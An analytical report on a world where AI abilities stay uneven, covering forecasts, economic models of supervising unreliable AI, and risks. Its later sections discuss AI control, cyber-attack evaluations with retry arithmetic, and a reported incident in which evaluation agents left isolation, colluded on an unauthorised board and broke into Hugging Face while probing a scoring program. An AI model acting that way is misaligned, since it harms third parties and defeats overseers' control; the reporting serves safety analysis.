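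But revenue also pays for chips, data and researchers, so commercial success funds further attempts to remove the weakness. Supervision also costs money and time. If an agent spends four-fifths of its time waiting for someone, a competitor that could safely do without that person might finish the same work in a fifth of the time. The incentive to remove the weakness grows as agents get faster. Customers might stop demanding better agents if supervision became very cheap, and the law might require a person regardless, but on present evidence this premise is probably the weakest.

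### Four ways the pattern could persist

The simplest way for a jagged-capability world to last is for one essential weakness to remain, as we have assumed so far. It is also the most fragile, because a single discovery could fix that weakness. The pattern could also last because new weaknesses replace old ones, because reliability improves but never enough, or because people deliberately hold AI back.

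The record best fits a pattern in which new weaknesses replace old ones. In Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2, for example, faults of taste had replaced invented facts as the main problem. He writes that every jump forward has so far left new places where people are needed. This is partly because users attempt more as AI improves. Once a system can write sound paragraphs, they soon ask it to run a research project.

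However, any fixed job has a limited number of ways to go wrong, so agents should be able to take over one job after another while people move to newer and less defined work. If the work left to people became a small part of the economy, this world would be hard to distinguish from one with capable general agents.

#### Reliability that never quite suffices

The time-horizon figures give a rough idea of how long reliability could remain the obstacle. METR found that the horizons it measures doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table shows how long it would be before agents reached various success rates on an eight-hour job. It starts from the third-hand estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 40-hour horizon at 50% success,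 and assumes that success falls with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Success rate on an eight-hour job | Doublings needed | Time if horizons double every 4 months | Time if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 99.9% | 15 | 5 years | 9 years |
| 99.99% | 20 | 7 years | 12 years |

Allowing for the much shorter horizons Naam gives for companies' own work adds about five doublings, or between 20 months and three years. These figures all fall well short of two decades, so reliability can remain insufficient for that long only if the trend slows, which might happen when spending stops growing. If horizons doubled only every two years, an agent would need 29 years to reach 99.9% reliability.

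These extrapolations have an uncertain starting point and mostly concern software tasks that a program can score. It is quite plausible that unevenness of this kind will last in work where a single failure could be ruinous, even if ordinary office work becomes safe to delegate.

#### Deliberate restraint

A world that depended on restraint would not strictly meet the definition, but the events of 2026 are an early test of how long restraint can last.

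In August, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

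These decisions show that a leading company will delay a valuable product it doesn't trust. But the delays lasted only weeks or months. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had its own reputation for going beyond its assignments. OpenAI had also said it would resume training when it had better safeguards, so its pause was meant to make AI safer to use, not to keep people in charge indefinitely. Successful pauses of this kind would help end a jagged-capability world.

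A lasting limit would need much wider agreement. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, so the company proposes a system that several laboratories in several countries could verify. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves. Under these conditions, voluntary restraint could slow progress for a while but is unlikely to last for decades, though a serious accident might change that.

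### What the forecasts imply

Forecasters rarely ask about jagged capability directly. Most of their questions concern the arrival of AGI, under definitions that differ a great deal.

The longest timelines come from the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Together, the experts' two medians suggest roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

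This leaves plenty of time for a jagged-capability world, but it doesn't predict one. The definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. AI could fall short of that in a few occupations, or only match an average professional in all of them, and still be trusted to do most work unsupervised. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

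In July 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus predicted much earlier dates: August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Metaculus settles these questions with lists of tests, and a system might pass every test but still fail too often, or too badly, to work unattended. If these dates are right, it is less likely that any ability will stay completely out of reach for decades, but reliability could still improve slowly.

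The AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast horizons double is the least favourable to the scenario. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, and the trend extended to open-ended work, agents would become reliable enough for many full-day jobs around 2030. Both conditions are open to doubt, because horizons are measured mainly on checkable tasks.

Forecasts about automated research also point to early change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His company sells AI models, but he also sees evidence that outsiders do not. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, were more cautious about speed. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that the growth rate of effective computing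 power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

The unevenness could persist even if an AI trained its own successor, because the successor might be better mainly at the things a program can check. None of these forecasts covers this scenario, which would require estimating whether, in some year in the 2040s, AI will both surpass the best humans at valuable work and still need supervision by employers on open-ended tasks because it fails too often or too badly.

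## Human roles and firms

If AI's abilities stayed uneven for decades, people would keep doing the parts of a job that nobody could trust AI with. The pay for that work and the number of people it employed would depend on how the parts of the job fit together.

### When one step limits the rest

Economists call work weak-link production when its worst-performed part limits the value of the whole. Michael Kremer gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 paper. In his model, a product requires many tasks, and all of them must succeed for it to have its full value. Several less skilled workers cannot replace one highly skilled worker. He called this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If qᵢ is the chance that task i succeeds, then:

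expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When ten tasks each succeed 90% of the time, the expected value is only 35% of the full value. If AI takes over nine of them and never fails, the expected value rises to 90%, and the remaining worker's care becomes more valuable. Raising her success rate by one percentage point now adds 1% of the full value, up from about 0.4%. But if the AI succeeds at one of its tasks only half the time, that halves the value of her work, however good she is.

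Kremer's model also predicts that firms will group workers of similar skill, because a careful worker adds the most value when working with other careful workers. By the same reasoning, the most careful people might end up working with the most reliable AI.

In some jobs, one failure doesn't spoil the rest of the work. A salesperson who loses one customer in ten keeps the other nine. But in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks most jobs are closer to Kremer's model, in which failing at one task can ruin the value of the others. Imas gives the example of a drummer, for whom being mostly on the beat isn't good enough.

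Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others. Suppose h hours of work on a task produce a quality of h / (h + 1), and a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks. Each gets two hours and reaches a quality of 2/3, so the product's quality is (2/3)⁴, or 0.20. If a machine takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as she did, at 2/3, she can spend four hours on each of the others and raise their quality to 0.8. The product's quality then rises to 0.28, a gain of 44%.

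Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise when firms automate part of a job. They argue that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of exposure to AI overstate how many people AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately.

They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be worthwhile. For example, a product might be worth $1,000 at full quality but sell for $250 because people do each of its two tasks at 50% quality. A $250 machine could raise either task to 90%. Automating one task would add only $200 to the product's value, less than the machine costs. Automating both would add $560 and cost $500. A firm in this position might automate nothing for years and then replace both workers after a small improvement in AI.

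Human work can also lose value when a job still needs a person, because the remaining step may need less skill than the steps AI took over. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a job's pay changes as its most expert task changes, if the price of expertise stays the same. A payroll clerk who used to interpret tax rules and now only chases missing timesheets is still essential, but many more people could do her job. And if payroll needs only one clerk instead of five, the other four gain nothing from the remaining human step.

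The order of the steps matters too. If AI can do three of a job's six steps and those three are consecutive, a person may need to check the work only once, after the third. If they alternate with human steps, there are three handovers to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this pattern. People use AI less in jobs where the steps suited to AI are scattered, and more for steps next to others that AI already does.

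### The price of supervision

Suppose a specialist can do a task by hand for $400. An AI does it for $5, and checking the result takes $80 of the specialist's time. One result in five is bad. The checker catches every bad result, and the specialist redoes it by hand. The average cost is:

$5 + $80 + (20% × $400) = $165

Supervised AI costs less than half as much as hand work, and nearly all of that cost is human labour, so making the AI free would save only another $5 per task. The cost of human labour per task falls from $400 to $160, so the firm would need 2.5 times as many tasks to keep the same number of specialists busy.

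If the firm leaves the AI unattended, it pays $5 per task plus the cost of any errors. If each uncaught error costs $10,000, unattended use costs less than $165 per task on average only when the AI fails less than 1.6% of the time. At the present 20% failure rate, it would cost an average of $2,005 per task.

Even a 1.6% threshold is too high, because an AI that fails less often is also cheaper to supervise. At that failure rate, supervised use would cost about $91. Unattended use becomes the cheapest choice only when the failure rate falls below about 0.8%.

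All these figures assume that the checker never misses a bad result or rejects a good one. The next table shows what happens when the checker misses some bad results.

| Share of bad results the checker catches | Cost per task if the AI fails 20% of the time | Cost per task if the AI fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $165 | $93 |
| 90% | $357 | $112 |
| 80% | $549 | $131 |
| 50% | $1,125 | $189 |
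| No checking | $2,005 | $205 |

With the less reliable AI, the checker has to catch about 88% of bad results, or the firm would do better having people do everything by hand. This assumes that people make no errors when they do the work by hand. If they made a $10,000 error in 1% of tasks, the checker would have to catch only about 83%.

The more reliable AI is much cheaper to supervise, even with a mediocre checker. But a checker who catches fewer than about 42% of its failures costs more than she saves. Those failures may be harder to notice because 49 of every 50 results are fine, and wrong answers can look convincing, as they did in the 2023 consultant experiment.

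If the AI could rank its results by risk well enough that the riskier half contained every failure, the firm could check only that half. At a 20% failure rate, supervised use with perfect checking would then cost $125 instead of $165.

### A model economy with 14 workers

The delegation example takes wages and prices as fixed, but AI would change both. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models how workers and AI form firms, what those firms charge and what people earn. The researchers emphasise that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

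The model separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, and more of it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well workers, human or AI, work together, and it determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows.

The example has 14 people, who differ in both.

| Role | Number of people | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
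| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, which gives extra weight to the lower one:

competence = 2 / (1 / average coding skill + 1 / average writing skill)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8 despite a coding skill of 9, because they write so poorly. In a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers, average coding skill and average writing skill are both 5, so the firm's competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". A team of people can be better than an AI that outperforms each of them individually.

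In a firm with m workers whose average coordination is c:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term represents the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term represents the trouble of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal. When c is below 1, this trouble eventually outweighs the benefit, so each firm has a best size:

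best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

For coders and writers, whose coordination is 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. Competence does not appear in this formula, so making everyone better at their tasks would not make firms larger. If coordination rises above 1, output per worker keeps growing with the firm, so there is no best size.

Without AI, the 14 people form two firms of seven, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. Imas and colleagues then add AI that firms can copy as often as they like. They measure pay in units of the cost of running one copy, and assume that anyone who stays out of these firms gets 0.25.

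| AI in the economy | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Coder's or writer's pay | Coordinator's pay | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| About average at both | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Superhuman at tasks only | 12 | 0.78 | 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Exceptional at coordination only | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
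| Superhuman at both | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

In the case closest to a jagged-capability world, AI is superhuman at tasks but coordinates only as well as the average person. Everyone still has a job, and AI-only firms are no larger than before. But coders and writers earn less than a tenth of what they earned without AI.

Their pay falls because the price of what they make collapses. One copy of the AI produces about 35 units of output at a cost of 1, so competition pushes the price of a unit from 0.30 to just under 0.03. A coder in a balanced team still makes almost 14 units, but they now sell for only 0.39 in total. She keeps working because that is more than 0.25. Her pay would buy about as much of her own product as before, but far less of anything that AI has not made cheaper.

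Coordinators were the lowest-paid workers in the economy without AI, but here they earn more than the specialists. They move into firms made up almost entirely of AI copies, where their own coding and writing hardly matter. A coordinator earns 0.48, and more than 80% of that comes from improving how the copies work together. Her pay is still only a fifth of what it was before AI arrived, so becoming more important relative to other workers does not protect her income.

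Full employment in this case also depends on people having no better alternative. If they could get 1 elsewhere, nobody would accept 0.39. Imas and colleagues tested the case where people could get 1 elsewhere, using an AI whose task skills were 4. When its coordination rose past about 0.85, AI-only firms became cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of employed coders and writers fell from twelve to zero at once. In another version, people and AI worked in the same firm, and human employment shrank gradually as the AI's task skills improved.

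The pay and employment figures come from one invented set of workers and prices, so they are useful mainly for showing that the two can move separately. The model also leaves out unreliability, the main difficulty of a jagged-capability world. Its AI has limited skill at some tasks but never makes a $10,000 mistake that someone has to catch. Adding unreliable AI and the cost of checking its work would probably increase the demand for people, and would make competence at a task valuable again for anyone who has to judge the result.

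Current AI seems well short of the level at which firms could grow without limit. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team would raise output by about 40% to 60%. Imas and colleagues think the estimate probably understates the value of AI teams, because it does not count the benefit of finishing sooner.

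### Where the work piles up

When GPT-4.1 reproduced the Cochrane reviews, the step left to people was emailing researchers for unpublished data. This takes little effort but can take a long time. If the researchers take three weeks to reply, a faster AI will not deliver the reviews any sooner.

Software firms have a similar problem with review. Developers submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to inspect before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

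The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, and the increase was not mainly in routine maintenance. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and attributed a rise of about 46% to AI. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

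The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by changing how it reviewed pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
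| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra work was approving changes without comment.

The evidence suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and any harm that takes longer to appear. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the errors may still be in the program. In terms of the delegation example, the company spent less on checking each result, and nobody yet knows how many $10,000 errors it missed.

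This company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, while the gains in its older code were small. But reviewers elsewhere are also under pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common.

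*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra programming reaches users. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

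The three economists think human work at the later stages is limiting output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if a stage of production gives equal weight to AI output and human effort, doubling the AI output without more human effort would raise the stage's output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

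A count of releases may understate progress, because each release could contain more than it used to. However, Demirer and colleagues also found that across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. If users need more time, the scarce resource would be their attention, and better checking would not help.

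Both studies cover software, where tests can catch many errors automatically. In fields without such tests, checking probably takes a larger share of the work. The checking bottleneck in software could, however, ease quickly if automated reviewers prove dependable.

### The jobs that remain

As AI becomes more reliable, checking makes up a larger share of the remaining human work. In the delegation example, when the AI fails 20% of the time, checking costs $80 per task and redoing bad results adds an average of $80. At a 2% failure rate, checking still costs $80 but redoing averages only $8, so about nine-tenths of the human work is checking. This could be dull, and people may become careless at it.

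The person who handles exceptions has fewer cases, but they are harder on average. If a payroll agent handles the ordinary cases, the clerk sees only those such as an employee who changed countries in March and has a disputed bonus. She also gets less of the routine practice that once helped her recognise unusual cases.

Other people would supply context that the AI lacks. Toner's colleague at Georgetown, who knows whom to ask and which guidance is out of date, already does this. Mollick did too when he told Claude Fable 5.2 that its literature course was no fun. Imas and colleagues cite a comparison in which commercial legal AI tools were 80% accurate at research overall and lawyers 71%, but the tools trailed lawyers by nine percentage points on tasks that needed judgement about context. A lawyer who knows the client could supply some of that context without doing the research herself.

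A coordinator divides a large job among people and agents, decides which work comes first and notices when two agents' work conflicts. In the 14-worker model, this is the best-paid human job when AI is superhuman only at tasks. The early evidence for it as a separate occupation is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other firms of the same age, and that their shares of managers and entry-level workers are both about 15% lower. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers' pull requests rose by about 86% after they began to use AI, the largest proportional increase of any group. Some people who used to coordinate full time may therefore go back to doing part of the work themselves, while specialists take on some of the coordination.

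Finally, someone has to sign for the result and answer for any errors. The law requires this in some professions, and customers may want it elsewhere. People could keep this job even if AI made very few mistakes. But a signature gives the customer little assurance if the person signing had no time to check the work or could not have found the error. A reviewer who approves twice as many changes as before, mostly without comment, is already close to signing without a meaningful check.

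In a small firm, one person might do all five of these jobs, but improvements in AI would affect them differently. Better memory would reduce the need for people to supply context, and better judgement would reduce the number of exceptions. Checking would become unnecessary only once failures were rare or minor enough to ignore.

### Where new checkers would come from

People have usually learned to judge work by doing it, often as juniors on the routine tasks that AI now does well. In Gans's model of task bundling, automating a task can eliminate the less expert job that included it while a top job survives. The firm would then keep the experienced worker who checks the work but lose the job in which her successor would have learned to do so.

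Some evidence suggests that junior jobs are already becoming scarcer. In an August 2026 update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Summarising this and related research, Imas and colleagues report that junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%, mostly because firms hired fewer people, while senior employment held steady or rose.

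This evidence does not settle whether AI is the cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in that industry. Studies of the whole workforce have also found very small effects. Imas and colleagues cite research in which chatbots barely changed total earnings or hours, although much of it predates capable agents. These results could still be consistent with the Stanford study, because young workers in exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that hiring fewer of them would hardly affect the total. The Stanford researchers report no widespread displacement.

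Even if AI is the cause, a shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose careers last 40 years and firms cut their intake of new workers by 19%. After ten years, the workforce would be only about 5% smaller than otherwise. If it takes ten years to become a good checker, the cut would not reduce the number of checkers during that time. A firm could therefore stop training people for a decade without noticing any harm, and if AI became reliable enough within that decade, there might never be any. In a jagged-capability world, AI would not become that reliable, and there would be too few checkers just as the last generation to learn the work by hand began to retire.

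Firms also have a growing financial reason not to train novices. In the delegation example, a task costs $400 when a person does it and $165 when supervised AI does it. If a novice costs the same as a specialist, each task the firm gives her for practice costs an extra $235, and 500 such tasks would cost an extra $117,500. When all tasks had to be done by hand, she learned by doing work the firm needed anyway. Now the firm would have to pay for her training separately, and a competitor that paid for no training could hire her afterwards.

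Novices might not need to do as much of the work themselves if they could practise on old cases with known answers, or check AI results in which a teacher had planted errors. This might teach checking faster than ordinary junior work does, since a novice could see hundreds of mistakes in a week and find out at once which ones she had missed. AI could also explain each case. Pilots already practise rare emergencies in simulators because practising them in the air would be unsafe.

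It is uncertain whether such training would be enough. Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the ones AI makes, and those change with each new model. He and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers remained much better than others at evaluating and correcting AI's code, and access to AI widened the gap. They also cite work suggesting that people who rely on AI for a long time can lose these skills. Experienced checkers may therefore need to keep doing some tasks by hand, which would cost their employers the same extra $235 each time.

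## Dangers of such a world

In a jagged-capability world, AI fails often enough that people have to stay involved. That costs money, but it might also make the world safer, because a system that needs help to finish a long task can't carry out a long harmful plan by itself.

### How failure might protect people

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist without the broad competence to carry out a complex plan across several fields. It would depend on people to fill in where it falls short, which would give them more chances to oversee it. Morris and colleagues say such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, though they want researchers to test this.

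The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built a 32-step simulation of a break-in at a company. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time and never recovered from an error would complete all 32 steps only 3% of the time.

Plans that need many agents face another obstacle, because agents often work badly together. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or checked their work badly. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. OpenAI researchers have also found that agents they train to work together easily fall into working separately.

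Toner tentatively adds that if human-AI teams persist, that is probably a good sign for AI control. In this approach to safety, developers assume that a powerful model may not do what they want and use other AI systems to monitor and restrict it. A model with known weak points should be easier to restrict than one without any.

### The Golem Problem

Morris and colleagues also describe the opposite worry, which they call the "Golem Problem". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay giant that is very strong and follows orders literally. A model with superhuman skill at programming or science but little sense of context might likewise pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

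Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Unreliability makes it harder for an AI system to pursue a long plan of its own. It does much less to prevent accidents, which require no plan, or misuse, where a person supplies the plan. A criminal can correct an agent's mistakes and tell it what to try next, as any other user can.

For a similar reason, the capability floor may be a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic acts usually need several abilities together, so a rising floor is a warning sign. This is convincing for a system that acts alone, but a person who uses AI to do harm needs it to be good only at the parts they can't do themselves.

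### What retries do for an attacker

Attackers also need less reliability than most employers do. Suppose an agent that tries to break into a network succeeds 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Now suppose a hospital's agent prepares prescriptions and gets 90% of them right. The chance that 30 in a row are right is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The hospital's agent is nine times as likely to succeed at any one task, but only the attacker can use an agent without checking its work. A bank that uses an agent to move customers' money has the same problem as the hospital.

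The attacker's advantage disappears if failed attempts have consequences. In the table, the attacker makes up to 30 attempts, and each failure carries some chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

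Even fairly weak detection therefore helps a great deal. Some attacks also allow only one attempt, such as a fraudulent request to a finance director who would be suspicious of a second. Others take too much work to repeat. If an attempt took a month of skilled work, 30 attempts would take two and a half years.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In METR's repeated runs, failures were concentrated in particular tasks, and they may be concentrated in particular targets too. Suppose an agent could always break into one network in ten and never into the other nine. If it made 30 attempts on one randomly chosen network, it would have only a 10% chance of getting in. If it instead made one attempt on each of 30 randomly chosen networks, it would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts therefore help a thief who will take money from anyone more than a spy who wants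 one particular file.

### Break-ins on simulated networks

Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence that AI is becoming good at dangerous work. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 the Anthropic model became the first to complete the evaluation's 32-step break-in, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. At that rate, someone who ran it five times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

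A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The tests favored an attacker who relies on retries, because nobody was defending the networks and the tests did not penalize actions that would normally set off an alarm.

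AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they designed their own experiments and built their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

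On this network, an attacker with the newest models would hardly need retries. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of the network's security features, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there were no security staff and nothing responded to incidents. The lack of staff and incident response is especially important because retries become much less useful when someone notices the failures.

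In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

There are many ways to break into a network, but a program can easily check whether an attacker has gained control. The results are therefore consistent with a jagged-capability world, where AI is strongest at work that is easy to check. But they make it hard to argue that unreliability will protect networks for long. In about eight months, the best models went from succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to succeeding in every finished run on a much harder one.

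### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI's unreliability seems to have been a better safeguard in biology, at least until mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI and the rest to use both the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

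Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. More of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far.

An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a moderate one.

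Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but laboratory work takes days and uses up materials, so nobody could repeat an attempt thousands of times as a program can. Many also had trouble getting useful help from the models, which often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

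Other evidence points towards a larger benefit. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond their reach. In Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, most participants said they could not have completed the task in time without the model. These are participants' opinions, and there was no comparison group, but the model was much newer than those in the trial. The trial can't show how much protection the difficulty of physical work still provides, because its models were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

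### Persuasion

AI can already beat skilled people at persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders could earn prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of ordinary members of the public, who could earn a £10 bonus.

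AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Most then returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

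The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, so it could fit in many more factual claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. These results suggest why a model that is very good at persuasion but poor at factual accuracy would be risky, an example Morris and colleagues give.

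In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These effects faded. In follow-ups to the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach people often, or just before they made a decision. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger, whereas most people can ignore a message.

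Persuasion is still well suited to retries, because failing to convince one voter has almost no consequences and there are millions of others. Persuasive AI also weakens the argument that AI is safer when people stay involved, since it might persuade its supervisors. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

All these experiments measured what AI does when someone asks it to attack or persuade. But in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into a real company without being told to: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

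METR's investigation of the case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, though METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

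The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

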